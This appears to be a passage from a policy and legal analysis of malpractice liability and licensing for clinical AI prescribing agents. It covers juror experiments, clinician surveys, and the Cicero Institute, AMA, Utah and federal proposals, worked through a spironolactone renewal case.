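Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and analyzed answers from 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Liable, according to Price and colleagues? | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Accepts | No | 5.77 | 5.45 |
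| Usual dose | Rejects | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |

Participants judged the physician most favorably for accepting advice to give the usual dose. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, the 2020 participants thought accepting it was slightly more reasonable than rejecting it for standard care, and the 2023 participants' ratings of the two choices did not differ significantly. Price and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, would hold the physician liable for accepting the unusual dose but not for rejecting it.

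A physician who rejected the unusual dose might still be safer in a real lawsuit. If she had indisputably given standard care, a judge could end the case before a jury heard it. Real jurors also hear experts from both sides and discuss the case together. In this experiment, the physician who rejected the AI's advice always turned out to be wrong, and participants may have held that against her even though she could not have known it.

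The penalty for rejecting advice to give the usual dose fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Either way, the 2020 figure is a poor guide to what a jury would do now.

German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice at about 6, whether the dose was usual or unusual, and rejecting the usual dose at 5.3. Their answers give no sign that medical experts would judge a colleague who trusted AI especially harshly, though the physicians all came from four university hospitals.

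### A missed brain bleed

A physician who reviews an agent's work may face a different accusation, that she missed something the software had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 adults. Some read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The other 652 read about one who missed bleeding in the brain, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

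| What participants learned about the brain scan | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Bernstein suggested that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they sympathize more with a radiologist who disagreed with it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That is probably part of the explanation, but participants may also have misunderstood the false-alarm rate. If half of all flags are false alarms, a flagged scan has a one-in-two chance of showing a real bleed, which is a very good reason to look at it again. Some participants may have taken the figure to mean that the software was no better than a coin toss.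 A defense lawyer would want the jury to hear this figure, and the patient's lawyer would need an expert to explain it.

In their 2026 study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. They gave 282 participants a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist still concluded there was none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% (74 of 140) when he had read it first without AI and then again with the flag.

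The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the radiologist's effort. Having physicians decide renewals before seeing the agent's recommendation could therefore protect them in court as well as preserve their skills, though it would take longer.

The experiments suggest that physicians have a legal reason to agree with AI even when they doubt it. A physician who disagrees with a flag does not yet know whether the software is right, so she can avoid this penalty only by going along with every flag. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the software.

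### How clinicians divide responsibility

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 prescribers, most of them from one university-associated hospital system, and found that they would hold organizations more responsible than individuals. In two of the survey's four scenarios, the agent neither told the clinician how confident it was nor asked for a review. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with it and recorded why. Each pair included one scenario in which the agent's confidence was low and one in which it was high.

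The gap between organizations and individuals appeared in all four scenarios and was least clear when an unsure agent had asked for a review and the clinician had agreed with the agent. But the average for individuals understates the clinician's share because it includes the patient, whom respondents held least responsible in every scenario, even though the patient had consented to the use of AI.

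Telling the clinician about the agent's uncertainty also had a fairly small effect by itself. In the cases that clinicians reviewed, respondents rated the clinician's responsibility 0.16 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the agent was unsure than when it was confident. Much of the difference between the reviewed and unreviewed cases could simply reflect the clinician's approval of the prescription. When the agent acted without asking anyone, respondents blamed its developer 0.29 points more if it was confident than if it was unsure.

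LaRocco and colleagues argue that the reason for the agent's uncertainty should also affect who is responsible. If several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not favor one, the clinician who chooses can fairly be held responsible for the choice. If the agent is unsure because it has rarely seen patients like this one, more of the responsibility should fall on the developer. The distinction is sensible, but a court could apply it only if the agent had accurately recorded why it was unsure.

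In their written comments, clinicians worried most about being blamed for the software's mistakes. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association asked lawmakers in November for protection from such liability claims.

### The moral crumple zone

Price's *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* describes the usual picture of medical AI, in which a clinician stands between the algorithm and the patient and decides what to do with the output. This arrangement can turn the clinician into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

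One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Their decisions made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame despite the misleading light. A physician who sees a tidy renewal request with no sign of a missing blood test is in a similar position.

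Medicine also has its own ways of directing blame toward individuals. For example, a malpractice payment made in a physician's name goes into a federal database and can affect her for the rest of her career.

However, a physician who has the full record, enough time and the power to refuse is not in a moral crumple zone. She controls the decision, and it is fair to hold her responsible for a careless approval.

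The risk of being sued may also keep reviewers attentive. It gives a physician a reason to open the file, and to turn down a job that gives her no time to read it. If reviewers faced no such risk, a company could hire whoever approved renewals fastest. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that accountability makes reviewers more careful. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

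But the students knew that someone would soon check their work, whereas a malpractice suit is rare and may come years later. In a 2020 *JAMA* review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no link between greater malpractice risk and better care.

A 2018 crash illustrates both sides of the argument. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver deserved some of the blame because she could have watched the road. But the risk of prosecution had not kept her attentive, and federal investigators criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly.

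Liability is most useful when the reviewer can do something about the danger. In the renewal case, the file had no potassium result, and fear of a lawsuit might make a physician refuse to approve the renewal without one.

### Three versions of the renewal case

Suppose the physician approved the woman's renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The agent's recommendation to renew was substandard care because the patient's potassium test was overdue, and the physician followed it. Under Price and colleagues' analysis, the physician would be liable. She could argue that physicians often approve renewal requests without seeing test results, and a court that relies on custom might accept this.

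Participants in the chemotherapy experiments were fairly tolerant of a physician who followed bad advice from AI, which gives her some hope. But jurors lack the expertise to choose a chemotherapy dose, and they would easily understand that nobody had looked for a blood test. If the screen had warned her that the potassium result was missing, she would be in much the same position as the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag. Utah's proposed presumption in favor of clinicians who act on faulty AI output might not protect her either, since a missing result is easy to notice.

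If the physician reviewed only a weekly sample that did not include this renewal, she neither followed nor rejected any advice about this patient. The patient's lawyer would look instead at the renewals the physician did review. Suppose the agent issues 500 renewals a week, 20 of them for spironolactone without a recent potassium test, and the physician reviews a random 50. She would see about two of the 20 each week. The chance of seeing none is about 12% in one week, but only about 1 in 5,000 over four weeks. After a month, she could hardly claim she had no way of knowing about the problem. If she had reported it and the deployer had ignored her, the deployer would be in a much worse legal position than she would.

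In the last version, the physician is only the medical director named on the prescription and reviews nothing. She might argue that she owed the woman no duty, because many states require a doctor–patient relationship before a patient can sue for malpractice. But the Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019) that a doctor can owe a duty without that relationship, if the patient foreseeably relies on the doctor's decision. A nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient with signs of infection, and by the nurse's account he said that the patient did not need to be in the hospital. The doctor had never met the patient, who died three days later.

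The hospital doctor had at least heard about that patient, while the medical director knew nothing about the woman in the renewal case. But if the medical director had approved a protocol that let the agent renew spironolactone without a potassium result, she could foresee that patients would depend on the protocol. A court would then have to decide whether a careful medical director would have approved it.

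If a physician only lent her name, the patient's lawyer would have fewer decisions to criticize. A jury might still think it careless to let a company put her name on prescriptions for patients she knew nothing about. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians for this alone, but patients can still sue. Pharmacies generally print the prescriber's name on the label, so a lawyer who did not yet know how the service worked would probably start with her.

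## Competing rules for licensing clinical AI agents and assigning responsibility

No statute yet settles who is accountable for the agent, so a lawyer would start with the physician named on the label. Legislatures could settle the question in 2027, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that lobbyists are already organizing campaigns in several states. Tanner quoted Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, who expects hospitals to face a patchwork of rules for the next one to two years.

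The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill for state legislatures that would license companies to treat patients through AI. The AMA, which represents physicians, supports authorizing an AI system for particular clinical functions but opposes licensing it as a physician. Utah's AI office has drafted a law that would let autonomous agents operate only under temporary contracts. In Congress, H.R. 238 would let an AI system count as a prescriber.

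| Question | Cicero Institute | AMA | Utah's draft law | H.R. 238 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission? | The company that runs the service | The AI system, for a defined function | The company, under a temporary agreement | The AI system |
| What evidence earns it? | For a full license, performance at least as good as a careful clinician's | Evidence that it performs that function well | Whatever the agreement requires | State authorization and FDA review |
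| Who supervises? | A medical director and a state official | Physicians and health systems, within their control | A clinician before each action, or the state under an agreement | Left to the states |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, with a limit on some damages during the trial period | Developer, health system or physician, depending on who could have prevented it | Anyone who controls an agent that acts before review | Left to state law |
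| Who can revoke it? | The state official | Authority depends on continued performance | The state, by ending the agreement | The state or the FDA |

### Academic designs

Bressman and colleagues made an early case for licensing clinical AI agents in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They modeled their proposal on the rules for advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An agent would have a limited scope of practice and work under oversight.

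An accompanying editorial expressed doubts about the model. One weakness is that it relies on practitioners to recognize when they need help. A nurse practitioner who is unsure about a patient's kidney function can stop and order a test, and state supervision rules depend on her doing so. The model could still work if the license listed the cases in which the agent must stop, such as a spironolactone renewal without a recent potassium result.

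In May 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that AI systems pass exams and then work through supervised stages before they practice alone. Few states have the staff to write such exams, but every state could accept the results of a national one, as they do for most American physicians. The supervised stages matter more than the exams because exam questions include facts that a real patient may leave out.

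Oscar Freyer, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues in Dresden argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that American and European medical device rules suit products with a narrow, fixed purpose and fit AI agents poorly. They suggested that in the short term, regulators could choose not to enforce some requirements. Later, companies could volunteer for a separate pathway that relies on continuous data from real patients. In the long run, regulators could treat agents somewhat like doctors in training, who gain autonomy as they show they can work safely.

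The first step is the riskiest, because patients would lose some protection before anything replaced it. The FDA's hands-off approach to prescribing agents already resembles this step. A regulator could reduce the risk by making its leniency conditional on reports of all serious injuries, and by applying the full rules again to any company that failed to report them.

These academics have less at stake than a trade association, but some have commercial ties. Gilbert has consulted for digital health companies, and Emanuel has worked with a venture capital firm that invests in health care.

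### The Cicero Institute's model bill

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), published by the Cicero Institute in August as version 2.0, would create a new kind of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". This provider would be a company, so the software itself would hold no license. Version 2.1 followed on September 25, and Nonalgorithmic's account of it matches the August text on the main points. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa this year. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir, and his venture capital firm, 8VC, invests in health technology.

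Whether a company needs a license depends on how independently its AI acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. A company needs no license for software that only suggests treatments for a chronic illness, but it needs one if the software orders the drug itself, even if a human supervises it. Licensed services could order any prescription drug within their approved scope except controlled substances.

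A new company would normally spend two years on a provisional license. During that time, the state's division director could restrict the service to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, or require a physician to confirm a set number of decisions first. The company would get a full license once its performance met or exceeded human benchmarks, and it could apply to end the provisional period early.

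However, the limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to "high-need" patients who consent and have a physician's referral or attestation. High-need patients include those who have multiple chronic conditions or cannot see a clinician soon enough. The exception would help patients who have the most trouble getting care, but a new agent's mistakes could also do the most harm to many of them. The woman in the renewal case, who has heart failure and high blood pressure, would probably qualify.

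**Deadlines.** The director would have 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and another 90 to grant or refuse the license, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional license after swearing that it had met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. This license would last 90 days or until the director decided, whichever came first. A slow agency could not block a company by ignoring its application, but patients might use a service for up to three months that no official had finished examining.

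An advisory board of nine would include four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The governor would appoint all nine and could remove any of them at any time. A general rule that materially restricted what licensed AI companies may do would need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The clinicians and the public member have only five votes, so the other four members could together block any such rule. The director would also have to show that the rule was the least restrictive way to address a risk supported by substantial evidence. Suspending one company would not require a board vote.

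The Institute wants to stop clinicians from using the board to protect their own business, as North Carolina's dentists did. That danger is real, but clinicians with four of nine seats could not pass a rule alone even under a simple majority. The two-thirds requirement therefore mostly protects AI companies from rules that clinicians and at least one other member support.

The company would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and coverage for claims made after it closes. The bill gives the example of a policy that pays up to $1 million per injury and $3 million in total. Ten claims of $300,000 in a year would use up that policy, but the bill requires coverage to reflect the number of patients, so a state could demand much more.

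The state would cap non-economic damages, such as those for pain and disability, for companies that hold provisional licenses and substantially comply with the act. Each legislature would set the amount. The cap would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct, and patients could still recover all their medical bills and lost wages. The cap would affect retired people most, because they have few wages to lose, and they are likely to be among the main users of a renewal service.

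Any company whose AI acts on its own, even under supervision, would name a physician as medical director to oversee its safety rules and decide when the AI must hand over a case. The director would not be liable merely because the AI made a mistake. The wording seems to allow a suit over the director's own careless oversight, but a company would probably argue that it does not. No other licensing board could restrict clinicians' reliance on a licensed service, although boards could still discipline people for their own independent conduct.

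The company would have to keep a record of each version of its software for two years so that officials could reconstruct a decision, but in some states a patient can sue after that period ends. The requirement also excludes components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, even though that model could be the component that produced the decision in an agent built on it.

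Despite these problems, the bill would benefit patients. A company whose AI treats them would owe them a professional duty, and they could hold it to the standard of a reasonable human clinician without having to prove that software can be negligent or that it counts as a product. The Cicero Institute also argues that people already use unregulated health apps, and that long waits for care cause harm too. These are good reasons to license AI services, but they don't explain why patients should bear part of the cost of a new company's mistakes. The Institute's summary for legislators gives another motive, promising investors "Market Certainty" and calling the bill an "Anti-California" strategy. The summary also states that the Medical Board would verify a company's safety data, but the August text gives that job to the division director.

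Federal law also limits what the bill can do. The bill describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device, but a state cannot change the federal definition of a device. Federal drug law requires a prescriber "licensed by law to administer such drug". The bill would let an AI company order drugs, but only people or organizations with separate state authority could administer them, so the company's license might not meet this requirement.

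The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and corporate members to write model bills, has considered a *Clinical AI Services Act* that repeats the Cicero definitions, the nine-member board and the two-thirds rule almost word for word. In June the act was a draft submitted by a member. Drafts become official ALEC policy only after legislators on ALEC's board approve them. If they approved this one, the bill would probably reach far more statehouses.

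### The AMA's position

On October 13 the AMA published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes four questions about what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. Nonalgorithmic quotes the framework's principle that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance."

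A footnote in the framework defines "licensure" as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". An agent might therefore earn permission to renew statins, for which missing a blood test is fairly low-risk, but not spironolactone. This is narrower than a license for a company, and closer to how a hospital lets a surgeon perform only certain operations.

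The AMA's liability brief, which followed on October 29, would assign responsibility according to each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make a clinic cover losses that the developer was better placed to prevent.

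In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). In a press release, it distinguished AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine. It also asked lawmakers that month to protect physicians from liability claims over AI.

The AMA has a clear interest in these rules because AI agents could compete with its members, and injured patients could sue its members over the agents' errors. In earlier comments on the White House's AI plans, the AMA supported limits on "physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". A physician could misuse the phrase "meaningfully exercise" by accepting a job that allows too little time for each case and then citing the lack of time as a defense.

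A court could prevent this by asking whether a careful physician would have taken the job at all. The patient faces a more serious difficulty. If three parties each answer only for what they controlled, she has to find out who controlled what, and each will have reasons to blame the other two. The principle is a fair way to divide damages among the defendants, but it would work better if the patient could first collect the full amount from one of them.

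### Utah's draft law

On November 24, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft proposal called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", written with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session. The draft has no bill number yet, and the Office describes it as "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic.

The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system may write notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides.
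- A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a clinician reviews the case.
- An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or prescribe drugs with no "meaningful review" by a clinician.

(This is not the same as the FDA's "action directing" software, which only tells someone what to do.)

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement like Doctronic's, with regular audits. An agreement could reduce a company's fine for a violation or give it time to fix the problem, but could not waive malpractice liability.

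Much depends on the definition of meaningful review. A licensed clinician must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- reviewing only a sample of cases
- reviewing a case after the patient has already received the output
- checking nothing more than whether the software ran or a form has no blanks
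- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The last item applies directly to the physician who has 58 seconds per renewal. It could also affect Doctronic's first phase, in which physicians approve every renewal. A patient's lawyer could argue that a physician with no laboratory results has too little information to judge a spironolactone renewal. If a court agreed, the company would have been running an autonomous system without knowing it.

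The draft is more lenient toward clinicians than toward companies. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not by itself fall below the standard of care. If a clinician acted on a wrong output, courts would presume she had met the standard unless the system had shown something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect hospitals or developers, and a patient could overcome it by proving that a reasonable clinician would have caught the mistake. Since patients normally have to prove negligence anyway, the presumption may change fewer verdicts than either side expects.

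When an AI system acts before a clinician reviews the case, anyone who controls the system would be subject to malpractice suits, just as health care providers are. This would include the developer and anyone else who can deploy, configure, limit or switch off the system, even without formal authority. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would be a large change for Utah, which ordinarily makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

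The definition of control may be too broad. Nonalgorithmic points out that it could include a hospital that configures the system. It might even include a reviewing physician who has the power to switch the agent off. If so, she would have a reason to refuse that power, and patients would lose a safeguard. The legislature could fix this by exempting employees and contractors who use the switch on a company's behalf. A hospital that configures the agent differs from such a physician because it can decide whether the agent checks for a blood test.

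For every AI tool, hospitals would also have to record the version in use, its class, the patients it serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must step in, who is told of a failure, and who is legally responsible. They could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment, payment or licensure. The state would enforce these duties through the facility's license, so the duties might not cover an online company that has no facility.

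Companies can object that the draft offers them no permanent license. Investors may hesitate to fund a service that depends on a temporary contract, especially if an injured patient can collect full damages from any one company. But for now, the published results from Utah's pilot are too limited to justify a permanent license. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists protecting the public and fostering innovation among its three objectives, and the draft would make its agreements the only legal route for autonomous agents. Because the office has both objectives, a separate body that could veto its agreements would be a useful check.

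### Federal routes

H.R. 238 would let an AI system prescribe only with authorization from both a state and the FDA. The bill would make clear that a prescriber need not be human, which goes further than exploring the possibility of AI prescribing, as physicians who put a resolution to the AMA in 2026 described it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

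The bill leaves supervision, insurance and compensation to the states. That is defensible, since states already regulate practitioners and could attach conditions when they authorize an agent. But if an agent went through FDA premarket approval, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel* might block a patient's claim that its design was unsafe. Congress could avoid this problem by stating in the bill that FDA review does not affect a patient's right to sue.

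Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, is working on payment instead. His committee announced a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on October 29 and took comments until December 1. Among other things, the draft would have Medicare test payments for AI that does clinical work independently, according to Nonalgorithmic. A fully licensed company can still find few customers if no insurer pays. Under the Cicero bill, for example, states could not seek federal matching funds for these services until Medicare and Medicaid officials confirmed that the services qualify.

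Paying for autonomous AI before anyone has shown that it is safe could spread a faulty agent quickly, and companies that sell such agents would benefit whether or not they were safe. But Medicare already records which of its patients go to the hospital. If it randomly chose which clinics could bill for an agent and compared hospitalizations afterward, it could produce the evidence that Utah's pilot lacks. Whether the draft is a good idea depends largely on whether Medicare would have to run such a randomized test.

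Under existing law, the FDA could require prescribing agents to go through device review. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. Developers object that device review is too slow for software that changes every few weeks. But since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for specified changes in advance, so a company can make them without a new application. Such a plan might cover an updated drug list more easily than a new language model. The FDA also has its own incentives, because manufacturers' fees fund a large part of its device program.

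Another federal change may make Utah's plan harder to carry out. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how developers built a predictive tool or how well it performs. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool. A large hospital can insist on it in a contract, but a rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

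### The renewal case under three sets of rules

**Cicero.** The deployer would hold the license. The service would probably count as fully autonomous because a physician reviews only a weekly sample, so the woman would have to acknowledge that it has no routine human oversight. Her lawsuit would then be much like one against a nurse practitioner's employer.

If the deployer still had a provisional license, the damages limit could reduce what the patient collects. Suppose a jury awards her $50,000 for medical bills and $400,000 for pain and lasting weakness, and the state limits the second amount to $250,000. She would collect $300,000 instead of $450,000. Her lawyer could try to remove the limit by arguing that the deployer was reckless because it knew the agent had no laboratory results. If the reviewing physician was also the medical director, the patient would have trouble suing the physician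 over this one renewal, but might succeed with a claim that the physician had overseen the safety rules carelessly.

Under the AMA's approach, the developer would be responsible if it built an agent that could not check for a blood test, and the deployer would be responsible for using that agent to renew spironolactone. The physician would not be responsible for this renewal because she never saw it, but she might be responsible for ignoring the same problem in her weekly samples. The AMA's brief is not a law, so the patient would benefit only if a court or legislature adopted its approach. Even then, the patient would have to work out which company had decided to go without laboratory results.

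Under Utah's draft, reviewing a weekly sample is not meaningful review, so the service would be legal only under an agreement with the state. The developer and the deployer would both count as controllers, and the woman could sue either for malpractice and collect the full amount, so the developer would still have to pay if the deployer went bankrupt. However, Utah limits non-economic damages in malpractice cases to $450,000, and companies that the law treats as providers might claim that limit too.

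The draft would also help her if a physician had approved the renewal first but could not see any laboratory results. A doctor's signature alone would not protect a company from liability under the draft, so her lawyer could argue that the review was not meaningful and that the companies were therefore liable as controllers.

None of the three sets of rules expressly requires a potassium test before an agent renews spironolactone. After the woman's injury, Utah could add the requirement to the company's agreement, or end the agreement if the company refused. Under the Cicero bill, an official could suspend the company, but would probably need six of the board's nine votes to require the test from every licensed company.
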